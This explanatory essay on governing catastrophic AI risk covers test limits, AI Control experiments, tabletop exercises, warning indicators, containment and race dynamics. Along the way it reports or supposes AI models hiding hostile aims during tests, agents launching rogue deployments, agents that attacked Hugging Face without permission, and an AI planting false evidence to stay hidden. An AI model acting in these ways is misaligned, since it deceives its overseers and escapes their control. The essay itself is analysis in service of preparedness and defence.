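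Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect those lessons to carry over. A weak system with hostile aims gains nothing by rebelling, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of what it would do if it could win. Testers could stage a false opportunity to take over, but a system clever enough to use a real one might recognise the fake. A real opportunity would not be a test, because nobody could stop a system that took it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with space probes, which engineers check thoroughly on the ground but sometimes still lose to a fault that appears only in space.

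Häggström likewise doubts that tests before release can protect people from such a system, because its developer may already be using it for research.

One reply is that AI systems will probably not go from harmless to unstoppable in one step. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes from a study of four companies that agents used inside them plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people's knowledge. But METR adds in its list of incidents that agents seem far from able to sustain one against a determined effort to shut it down. Researchers can therefore study systems that misbehave but can still be stopped. How much they learn depends on how long this period lasts, and on whether developers remove the causes of misbehaviour or only the kinds that testers can see.

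Researchers can also test safeguards without trusting the model. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues assumed that GPT-4 was secretly trying to insert harmful code into its work. One team devised attacks for it to carry out, and another tried to catch them using a weaker model and limited human checking. Safeguards that hold against a model directed to attack as effectively as it can should also hold against one that hides its aims. This is probably the best answer to the problem of models recognising tests, because the result does not depend on the model's good behaviour. The method stops working once a system can devise attacks that the testers could not have thought of, and a system would have to be at least that capable to overpower humanity.

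People have sometimes relied on theory when a test would have been too dangerous, as physicists did before the first nuclear explosion. They understood the reactions well enough to calculate their limits. But nobody can yet calculate from an AI model's internal structure what it will try to do in a new situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a clean test record cannot prove that a system able to overpower humanity is safe. Their argument about testing does not settle whether such a system would be hostile. Tests can still give people good reason to stop, because a model that deceives its supervisors while it is weak should not be made more powerful. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a system able to overpower humanity. Someone who accepts only their argument about testing could allow it later, if researchers learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings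 well enough that they don't need to see how it acts when it could take over.

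## How can governments and societies rehearse an AI disaster?

In a *tabletop exercise*, officials or managers talk through their decisions in a simulated crisis. Governments can use one to find out whether officials would know what to do if an AI model escaped, which tests of the model cannot show. An exercise puts nothing real at risk, so it can cover disasters that would be too dangerous to stage.

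### How an exercise works

The research institute RAND runs two-hour exercises for 10 to 16 participants, who don't need to prepare (*Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025).

1. *Scenario.* The designers write a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. Participants assume that anything the scenario doesn't mention, such as national politics, is as it is today.
2. *Roles.* Each participant plays a senior official and represents that office's interests, without having to imitate the person who holds it. A facilitator plays the president's national security adviser and chairs the meeting.
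3. *First turn.* An expert briefs the group on the crisis but leaves important facts uncertain. The group discusses its aims and recommends a course of action.
4. *Second turn.* The crisis develops, usually for the worse, and the group has to decide again.
5. *Review.* Participants reconsider their first decisions, and in some runs they work out what could have prevented the crisis. Analysts then compare notes from several runs and list the questions nobody could answer and the tools and plans that people wanted but did not have.

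In the blackout example, ministers might first hear that the power has failed across a continent and nobody knows why. In the second turn, they would learn that an AI agent caused the failure and that hospitals use the same model. The most useful finding might be that none of the ministers knew whom to call at the cloud company.

### Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe worked with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, to run exercises in three countries. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) published the results in July in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*.

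In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional frontier model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so ministers who acted against the company would have to admit their own failure and damage a national asset. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone could download its files. Ministers could pressure FlowGPT's developer but had no such influence over copies of the second model.

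The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. They could not judge the model independently and had to rely on what its developer chose to tell them. They did not know which power stations, hospitals or government systems were most exposed, so they could not decide what to protect first. International negotiations were too slow to help.

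Governments could fix several of these problems with little effort. They could quickly agree on a definition of a crisis, and a government that funds a developer can make sharing information a condition of the funding. The downloadable model is a much harder problem. The officials' main option would be to strengthen the systems it might attack, which takes far longer than a crisis allows.

### Rogue agents and an engineered virus

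RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times in 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and reports of similar attacks are arriving from around the world. Nobody knows who is behind them. A week later, participants learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and taking over factories, and they do not communicate.

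Participants' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they would have treated the attack as an act of war and prepared to forestall Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in a broad coalition. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess could bring two nuclear powers close to war when they most needed each other's help.

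Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. But participants did not know which machines to switch off first, or whether the government could switch them off. They also wanted communications that the agents could not have compromised, backup systems for finance, food and health care, and a channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. Some thought ordinary citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that citizens would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

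Only 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government officials, and one group had a single official among its 12 members. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. The results are therefore better evidence of what well-informed people would ask for than of how a real cabinet would behave.

Another report titled *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second set of exercises, ten runs of a biological scenario called "Viral Uplift" with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus designed with AI, which causes a pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI had fundamentally changed the biological threat or only made it larger, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their highest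 priority was better surveillance for new diseases. This is sensible because early detection helps against any outbreak, whether or not AI was involved.

### Five futures in Ottawa

Canada tried a broader approach on 26 March 2025. The government's Privy Council Office and a think tank, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. The participants considered five ways AI might develop by 2030, rather than managing one crisis. Three involved superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at most or all mental tasks. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, sets out the dangers and possible responses.

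| AI in 2030 | Main danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Little more capable than before, but easier to control | Misuse | Encourage people to use AI, and strengthen cyber defences |
| Advanced, but below human level | Gradual loss of human influence | Manage the disruption, and coordinate regulation |
| Two or more superintelligences under human control | A very fast war between AI powers | Cooperate internationally to reduce conflict |
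| One superintelligence under human control | Global tyranny | Cooperate to make sure it serves everyone |
| One or more superintelligences that nobody can control | An existential catastrophe | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building one |

The table lists no response to an uncontrollable superintelligence that already exists. That is probably realistic, so governments have to notice the danger and act while the systems are still weak enough to stop.

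### What a preparedness plan contains

A participant in an April 2025 exercise about a possible loss of control at an AI company complained that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). That July, RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that experts did not agree on the best warning signs, and that there was no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Chinese authorities now list AI incidents with epidemics and natural disasters as possible causes of catastrophe, but *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) describes China's preparations as underdeveloped.

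#### Warning signs

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has adapted a method that intelligence agencies used in the Cold War to watch for missile launches and troop movements. Analysts list *indicators*, the things to watch for, then collect *indications*, the evidence that these things are happening. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, skilled pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from intended behaviour. They report that all seven have already appeared somewhere, so the warning levels depend on how widespread and serious the evidence is.

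| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | No signs in research, tests or real use |
| 1 (low) | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 (medium) | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same sign |
| 3 (high) | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern |
| 4 (severe) | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 (emergency) | Control mechanisms have broken down, and corrective measures fail |

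The levels are hard to apply. OpenAI's agents were in a test when they attacked Hugging Face in July, which suggests level 1, but they damaged a real company's systems, and measurable harm belongs to level 4. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not say which level the world has reached. They warn that dangerous systems may already be widely used by level 4, and that AI may act faster than people can respond.

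#### Thresholds and authority

Speed is the main reason to agree on thresholds in advance. Suppose an escaped agent copies itself and the number of copies doubles every 15 minutes. If ministers spend two hours debating whether this is a crisis, the number doubles eight times, to 256 times what it was when they started.

*When Should an AI Incident Trigger an International Response* proposes eight criteria for deciding when one country should alert others, and describes how they performed on real incidents. A developer's loss of control over its model would trigger an alert at once, even if the model had not yet hurt anyone. This rule will produce some false alarms, but an unnecessary alert does far less harm than a late one. A government would need stronger evidence to shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on.

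The plan also has to state who acts when a system crosses a threshold. For the update agent, it would name the official who can order the cloud company to stop the model, a deputy for nights and holidays, and the law that gives them this power. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers write such procedures and practise them regularly. They want governments to consider making AI incident reports compulsory, and to create safe channels for company employees to raise the alarm.

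#### Means of containment

Containing an AI system requires cutting it off from what it needs to operate. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The right method depends on whether the system is resisting. If many agents have simply begun to interact too fast for people to follow, automatic circuit-breakers can stop them, just as stock exchanges use circuit-breakers to halt trading in a crash. Companies and governments could install these now without much political difficulty.

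An AI system that deliberately resists control will adapt to people's responses, so Gruetzemacher recommends planning a series of increasingly drastic steps. Staff would first isolate particular machines. If that failed, governments would shut down networks and data centres. As a last resort, they would cut off electricity and stop factories, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential outcome. They would also have to remove the threat before restoring service, because dormant copies of the system could restart.

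A shutdown, the last resort, could itself kill a great many people, so a leader might hesitate until it was too late. Gruetzemacher therefore recommends investing in food supplies, medicines and backup power as protection against AI. A government that knows its people can survive a shutdown is more likely to order one in time.

### Dark speculation

Exercises usually end with a list of gaps but no estimate of how much damage the disaster would do. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method of the same name that combines stories about disasters with the work of underwriters, who judge and price risks for insurance companies. The paper starts from the problem that analysts can't estimate the probability of an event nobody has thought of. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened so far is the worst that can happen.

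An agency's writers invent a specific catastrophe and add detail until someone could estimate the damage. They should include at least one step at which a different decision would have prevented the disaster. A separate group of underwriters then estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost. The agency combines these figures with estimates for real disasters, publishes the result and starts on another scenario.

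For each scenario, let λ be the expected number of such events a year and *L* the average loss from one. The expected yearly loss from all the scenarios is

λ<sub>1</sub>*L*<sub>1</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*L*<sub>2</sub> + λ<sub>3</sub>*L*<sub>3</sub> + …

An analyst who looks only at past events leaves out most of these terms. If there is a probability π that the analyst would have thought of a given scenario anyway, the average underestimate for that scenario is (1 − π)λ*L*. The writers have to keep their scenarios from overlapping, or they will count the same disaster twice in the sum.

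Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that a frightening story does not automatically get a high probability. But nobody can check an estimate for an event that has never occurred. Their model assumes that the underwriters' errors cancel out on average, which won't hold if they share a blind spot. They also warn that after imagining many disasters, a group may become overconfident and underestimate those it has not imagined.

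#### The terrorism insurance model

Each year, the US Treasury issues a "data call" that describes one imaginary terrorist attack and asks insurers what their losses would be. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia and launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider at about the same time. The Treasury gives the exact coordinates of the crash and tells insurers to assume that cloud service returns within a week. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) suggest that the government copy this exercise for AI.

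All but the smallest insurers have had to take part in the terrorism insurance data call since 2017, and at least 90 per cent respond. They estimate the total damage from an attack scenario and how much they and the government would each have to pay. The estimated losses from an attack on nuclear power plants were more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year. Unlike compulsory liability insurance, a data call does not require anyone to sell cover for AI disasters.

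The blackout could go through the same process. The writers would specify the date, the 300 grid operators, the faulty update and the two months without power. Engineers might object that some operators would install the update a day later, and the writers would revise the story. Suppose the underwriters then agree on a loss of $10 trillion but put the yearly probability anywhere from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, with a median of 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $10 billion a year at the median probability and ranges from $0.5 billion to $100 billion across all the estimates.

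Estimates that span a 200-fold range can still be enough for a decision. The software firm could have kept human approval for about $10 million. Even at the lowest estimate, this would be worthwhile if it removed more than 2 per cent of the risk, so the agency could recommend it without settling who was right about the probability. The estimates would be much less helpful for a measure that cost $5 billion a year, because it would be well worth the money at the highest estimate but not at the lowest.

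The terrorism data call mainly collects information on losses, so underwriters would get less practice estimating probabilities, the most uncertain part of an AI estimate. Carpenter and colleagues also acknowledge that an AI disaster could be global and set off further disasters, and that a programme on this scale might look very different from the present one. They reply that insurers already estimate the damage from epidemics and cyberattacks, and that this damage would be much the same if AI caused them. This is a good argument about disasters whose losses are hospital bills and the cost of rebuilding factories, but it does not apply to extinction or a permanent loss of control, which no insurer has experience valuing.

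### Gaps, but not probabilities

Exercises are good at revealing missing plans, and a single run is enough to reveal one. If experienced officials in a calm discussion cannot find out who has the power to close a data centre, they are unlikely to manage it during an attack.

Exercises provide almost no evidence of how likely a disaster is. All four Robot Insurgency groups faced rogue agents because the designers had put them in the scenario. Smith and colleagues focused on loss of control because it could do so much harm, and they say it is unclear how it might happen. A vivid exercise may still make participants feel that the event is likely.

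Participants may also accept assumptions that would be wrong in a real crisis. In the second turn of Robot Insurgency, a briefing told them that AI agents were responsible. Real officials might argue about this for weeks, and an AI system could plant evidence against China to stay hidden. Designers can test how much an assumption matters by changing it and running the scenario again. RAND plans to give future groups tools that earlier groups lacked, such as a way to identify an attacker quickly, and see whether they do better.

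Most scenarios also stop well short of extinction. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, senior leaders dealt with an imaginary pandemic that extremists had started with the help of AI. According to NTI's *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, the pandemic killed 60 million people, less than 1 per cent of humanity. The criminals in FlowGPT threatened far fewer people. Robot Insurgency comes closest to an existential disaster, but it ends about a week after the first attack, before it is clear whether people regain control.

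### Exercises for existential scenarios

Gruetzemacher distinguishes disasters in which it would be extremely costly to regain control from those in which it would be impossible. Officials can rehearse their response to the first kind. They cannot rehearse a recovery from the second, so the exercise has to run backwards, like a reverse stress test. Participants would start with people having permanently lost control, look for the last moment at which someone could have prevented it, and then ask what would have made that moment come later. Gruetzemacher's suggestions include power switches that only people can operate by hand, and robots whose hardware will not act without a coded authorisation. These barriers would rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligent system could not get round.

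People would be the weak point, because an AI that cannot break a code might persuade whoever holds the key to hand it over. An exercise on existential risk should therefore include a team that plays the AI and can lie, bribe, copy itself and exploit distrust between governments. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, the designers wrote the agents' moves in advance. Officials who lost to a human team would learn a great deal about their weaknesses, but winning would prove much less, since a superintelligent system could think of moves that no human team would.

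An exercise on the gradual loss of human influence needs a different format, because there is no single moment of crisis. Each turn could cover several years, in which participants decide whether to let AI run tax collection, the courts or the central bank. Each decision might look reasonable at the time. At the end, the facilitator would ask participants to reverse one of these decisions, and they would find out whether they still had the staff, money and votes to do it.

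Governments should also practise some of their plans in drills. A group can agree in two hours to disconnect a data centre, but only a drill will reveal that the switch is broken or that a nearby hospital loses its records. An exercise makes people safer only if someone fixes the problems it reveals, so a government could assign each problem to a named official with a deadline, and run the same scenario again a year later with different participants.

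## Can the risk be managed if responsibility is shared?

A government often cannot close a gap by itself when it discovers one during an exercise. To stop the agent in the blackout example, officials would need the cloud company to cut it off, the software firm to explain what it had done, and engineers at 300 grid operators to take over by hand. Under *distributed responsibility*, several parties each have a duty to reduce the same risk. Critics doubt that this arrangement can manage a danger this large. Some would give the task to a single authority, and others would stop frontier development altogether.

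### Why share it

No party sees or controls every step towards a disaster. A developer knows its model's faults but not what customers will connect it to, while a power grid operator knows its own equipment but not the model. A government can set rules for both, but it usually learns about faults after they do. Walther (2026), in *Tech Companies Can’t Stop an AI Apocalypse Alone*, similarly warns against relying on a handful of technology companies.

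Sharing responsibility also limits power. If a single body decided which AI systems anyone could build, it would have great influence over every economy and army, and there would be no equally powerful body to correct its mistakes or stop it from serving its own interests.

The third reason is defence in depth, which Dung and Mai (2025) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* with a comparison from accident research. Each safeguard is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

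### How much several safeguards help

Suppose the update agent can cause a blackout only if four safeguards fail: the developer's training, the cloud company's monitoring, the software firm's human approval and the grid operator's separate safety system. Each fails 10 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail together is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 cases. A single safeguard would have to be a thousand times more reliable than any of these to do as well.

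Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one cause that disables all four at once. That cause occurs in 1 per cent of cases. In the other 99 per cent, each safeguard fails independently about 9.1 per cent of the time. The chance that all four fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.0101

or about once in 100 cases. The shared cause makes the disaster a hundred times more likely. A fifth safeguard with the same weakness would barely change the result, while halving the shared failures would nearly halve the risk.

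Safeguards run by different organisations are not necessarily independent. All four parties might rely on the developer's test results. If the model behaved well only in tests, the developer would stop training it too early, the cloud company would monitor it too little, the software firm would drop human approval, and the grid operator would see no need for separate equipment.

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses in seven techniques for making models safe, mostly through training. They checked each technique against seven conditions that might make it fail, such as a sudden jump in capability or a model that pretends to share its developer's aims. The three techniques that developers could most easily use, including training on human feedback, shared nearly all their weaknesses. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model learned to behave well in training but differently elsewhere.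 The two with the fewest weaknesses would probably make models much less capable or much more expensive to train, so a company racing its competitors is unlikely to choose them.

Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It leaves out barriers outside the model, which probably have more varied weaknesses. For example, a safety system on separate equipment does not fail because a model has learned to lie. Parties therefore gain most from sharing responsibility when they do different things and base their decisions on different evidence.

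### One careless developer

If ten developers each had an independent 1 per cent chance a year of causing an existential catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> ≈ 9.6 per cent

a year, and about 63 per cent over a decade. Additional developers have the opposite effect to additional safeguards, because a disaster requires every safeguard to fail but only one developer.

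Suppose nine of the ten companies cut their risk to 0.1 per cent a year, while the tenth hurries to catch up and lets its own risk rise to 5 per cent. The total would be 5.9 per cent a year, most of it from the tenth company. That is lower than the 13.2 per cent it would be if the other nine had stayed at 1 per cent each, but they could not bring the total below 5 per cent however careful they were.

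Other parties could reduce the risk. If governments, cloud companies and deployers together stopped nine in ten of the failures that would otherwise become catastrophes, the original 9.6 per cent risk would fall to about 1 per cent. These outside barriers have to cover the careless developer, which will not accept them voluntarily. They cannot reach a company that trains a model in secret or in a country without such rules, and they might not stop a system that could overpower humanity.

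### Why races punish caution

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test problems for AI models, describes two fictional rivals, OrionAI and NovaMind, that must choose between strict and loose safeguards against misuse. Strict safeguards drive away some profitable customers. In the table, 4 is a company's best outcome and 1 is its worst, and OrionAI's number comes first.

| | NovaMind is strict | NovaMind is loose |
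|---|---|---|
| OrionAI is strict | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| OrionAI is loose | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If NovaMind is strict, OrionAI does better by being loose, because it gains customers while NovaMind still blocks many criminals. If NovaMind is loose, OrionAI still does better by being loose, because otherwise it would bear the burden of caution and lose customers. NovaMind reasons the same way, so both are loose and end up with 2, although both would prefer 3. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise describes companies that all spend less on safety than they would like and end up in roughly the same relative positions.

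People behave less mechanically than the table suggests. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. One company's carelessness or restraint can therefore spread to its competitors.

In some of these games, an accident harms only one company. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), for example, both players' unsafe choices add to the risk of an accident, but an accident harms only the leader. An existential catastrophe would ruin both companies, which gives each a selfish reason to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when that reason is strong enough to make them do so. In their model, two firms watch each other's progress and can change their speed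 at any time. Safety research advances steadily, and whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of it, there is a risk of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits.

Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it advances at full speed, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks when its rival does. Safety research moves at a fraction *g* of full speed. In the simplest version, the yearly risk is the same however far the leader is ahead of safety research, and there are two thresholds:

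lower threshold = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper threshold = (1 − *g*)α

If the risk is below the lower threshold, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing. Above the upper threshold, a firm no longer gains by racing constantly against a rival that does the same, and a joint slowdown can last. Between the two thresholds, either constant racing or a joint slowdown can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

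With α at 20 per cent a year, β at 10 per cent and *g* at one half, the thresholds are 5 and 10 per cent a year. Firms facing a 1 per cent risk would race even though a disaster would destroy them both. Doubling α and β would double both thresholds, so firms tolerate more danger when profits grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit. Managers who also cared about their own or other people's lives would slow down sooner.

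Openness also helps sustain restraint in the model. If a firm can hide a new AI model for a time, it can build a lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint then lasts only if the rival finds out soon enough. This supports Amodei's decision to put embedded evaluators first in his plan. Public commitments can also help by changing what companies expect of one another. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support for Amodei's idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools it would need.

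However, in their model, a leader that is already far ahead of safety research keeps racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. The model also assumes that both firms know the risk, but real estimates differ enormously. A chief executive who shared LeCun's view of the danger would see no reason to slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and calculates how harmful uncontrolled superintelligence would have to be for a pause to serve their own interests. Officials may not reason so calmly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that they might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind a rival. A race would also encourage secrecy, which makes mutual restraint harder.

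### Free riders and bystanders

Even without a race, each party may leave others to pay for safety. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) quotes Jason Matheny, who called extinction risks "market failures" because an individual who pays to reduce them gets no noticeable benefit.

Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and lowers the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. That saves eight million lives in expectation, worth $80 trillion at $10 million each. A developer's 10,000 employees and owners make up one in 800,000 of the people protected, so their share of the benefit is only $100 million. If the company counts only that share, the programme is not worth its cost.

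The result is very different for a large country. Americans are about 4 per cent of humanity, and their share would be more than $3 trillion, so the United States should be willing to pay for the whole programme even if no other country contributed. The free-rider argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on companies' generosity, but a poor excuse for large governments to do nothing. The argument is stronger for measures that need every country to give something up, such as a limit on training.

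Parties may also fail to act simply because each assumes that another will. In 1968 the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like someone having a seizure. Of those who thought they were the only listener, 85 per cent reported it before the fit ended. Of those who thought four others could hear, 31 per cent did. If five such people decided independently, the chance that at least one of them would report it was

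1 − 0.69<sup>5</sup> ≈ 84 per cent

so the victim was no safer with five listeners than with one.

The remedy, proposed by Dennis Thompson, is to assign each duty to a named person in advance. Others can still act as backups, as long as they do not relax because that person has the duty.

### A halt, a single project or strict licensing

Would a more centralised approach do better? *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates four strategies on how much of each of four dangers they would involve. One of these dangers is "bad lock-in", in which the world becomes stuck with harmful conditions, such as a lasting global dictatorship. Barnett and Scher belong to the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares also work.

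| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

*A coordinated halt.* Barnett and Scher want governments to stop frontier development worldwide until researchers have good reason to believe it can resume without catastrophe, which could take decades. They recognise that few governments would agree to this now. For now, they ask for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt quickly if governments decide to.

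A halt that worked would remove the race and the danger from a careless developer. But the low ratings apply to a halt that every important country obeys. If one country broke it secretly, the least trustworthy developer would take the lead. Whoever enforced the halt would also need control over the world's AI chips and could abuse that control. Barnett and Scher acknowledge this danger and would reduce it with a treaty that placed the same duties on all members. Their ratings also depend on their view that superintelligence built soon would lead to a loss of control by default. Someone who thought this unlikely would give more weight to the medicines and other benefits that a halt would delay.

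A single project could be national, with the US government taking charge of frontier development and seeking a lead large enough to prevent anyone else from building dangerous AI. This would end the race between American companies and might keep powerful models away from criminals, but it would probably intensify the race with China. Barnett and Scher list seven ways the project could fail, including theft, war, misalignment and an illegal seizure of power. If it had an independent 90 per cent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all seven would be 48 per cent.

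Success could be dangerous too. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials and taxpayers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. A president who controlled the only superintelligent system would need far fewer of them.

An international AI project, like the physics laboratory CERN, would make it harder for one country to dominate and would give members less reason to fight. Barnett and Scher think it might follow a halt, since otherwise competitors outside the project could race against it. A single laboratory would also have no rival using other methods that could catch its mistakes, such as a faulty test that all its staff trusted.

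Barnett and Scher do not assess strict licensing, but on their four tests it would probably fall between light regulation and a halt. It would bind careless developers at home, and a named official would have to approve each model. A regulator that can refuse models but not build them also has much less power than a national project. However, licensing by one country would not end the race with others, and a mistaken standard would affect every licensed developer at once.

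All three approaches still depend on many parties, so governments are choosing how much authority to centralise within a shared system. A halt needs chip makers, inspectors and dozens of governments to cooperate, and a licensing system needs testers who can find faults and cloud companies that refuse unlicensed developers.

### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with earlier general-purpose technologies and expect it to spread gradually, because organisations need time to adapt. They expect most harm to come from how people use AI, so they would put most defences where its output is used and very few in the model itself. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether a salesperson or a fraudster will send it, but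 a spam filter can still stop the fraud.

They call their strategy *resilience*, which means preparing society to limit harm wherever it comes from. They sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building expertise, through research funding and technical staff in government;
- early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers;
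- spreading power, through openly released models and several competing regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe the first three groups would help no matter how AI develops. They admit that the fourth could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and would pursue it cautiously.

Kapoor and Narayanan oppose attempts to limit who can build powerful AI, because the knowledge is already widespread and because one flaw could expose everyone if they all relied on a few approved models. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) replies to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), which concluded that AI is not normal. They estimate that restrictions could delay the wide spread of new capabilities by a few months at most. They also concede that resilience requires work from many more parties than restrictions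 do, and that the US government has a poor record of organising it. Their resilience strategy is therefore especially vulnerable to free riders and to duties that nobody performs.

The two Princeton authors call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They expect that a system that took orders too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

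Their main critics, in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, reply that the least cautious users determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals adopt official prediction tools slowly, but 76 per cent of doctors in one study used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI companies can use their own newest models immediately, and METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this has sped up their research. The critics accept that outside defences are valuable while AI is close to human level, but think they give only temporary protection, since good passwords stop ordinary criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service. They also recall that in early March 2020 some people thought a severe Covid pandemic was too uncertain to worry about.

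Another critic supports some of the same policies but starts from the opposite premise. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that because AI is abnormal, defenders cannot safely slow down while their adversaries become more dangerous.

The incidents of 2026 count against part of the Princeton view. Narayanan and Kapoor assumed that systems would have to earn access to important work, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face got into the company's systems without permission. However, METR thinks that agents are far from surviving a determined effort to shut them down, so ordinary defences still have time to help. A government that cannot tell who is right can begin with the first three groups of measures. Openly released models are the hardest case because nobody can recall them.

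### Could safety work make things worse?

So far the discussion has assumed that safeguards make people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present an argument that they could do the opposite. Imagine a climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will not prevent the fall, but it will let her climb higher first, so a friend should refuse. The argument about AI has four premises:

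1. A serious AI failure will certainly happen, such as one that kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time it first fails.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people should not make AI safer. The three philosophers offer this as a puzzle and challenge anyone who dislikes the conclusion to reject a premise.

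Cappelen and colleagues also answer several objections. Safety might improve faster than the danger grows, but they respond that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that each step closer to perfection is harder than the last. People might be able to limit the damage after a failure, but damage is easier to cause than to undo. People might also learn from the first disaster and prevent later ones, but Cappelen and colleagues reply that the same reasoning applies to each later failure.

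The first premise is too strong. At a constant risk of 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding failure for a century is 37 per cent, and it keeps shrinking after that. But if the risk started at 1 per cent and halved every year, the chance of avoiding failure for ever would be about 98 per cent. Halving the risk every year would be very hard while AI kept getting more powerful. Developers could also stop increasing AI's power at a level they can control.

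The comparison with climbing also fails after an accident. A climber who falls is back on the ground, but developers keep their chips, data and methods, and can go on building. An early disaster would protect humanity only if people responded by stopping or changing course. They sometimes do, as when the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide led the United States to pass much stricter drug laws in 1962. But a company may instead repair one fault and carry on, leaving people still at risk of a larger disaster.

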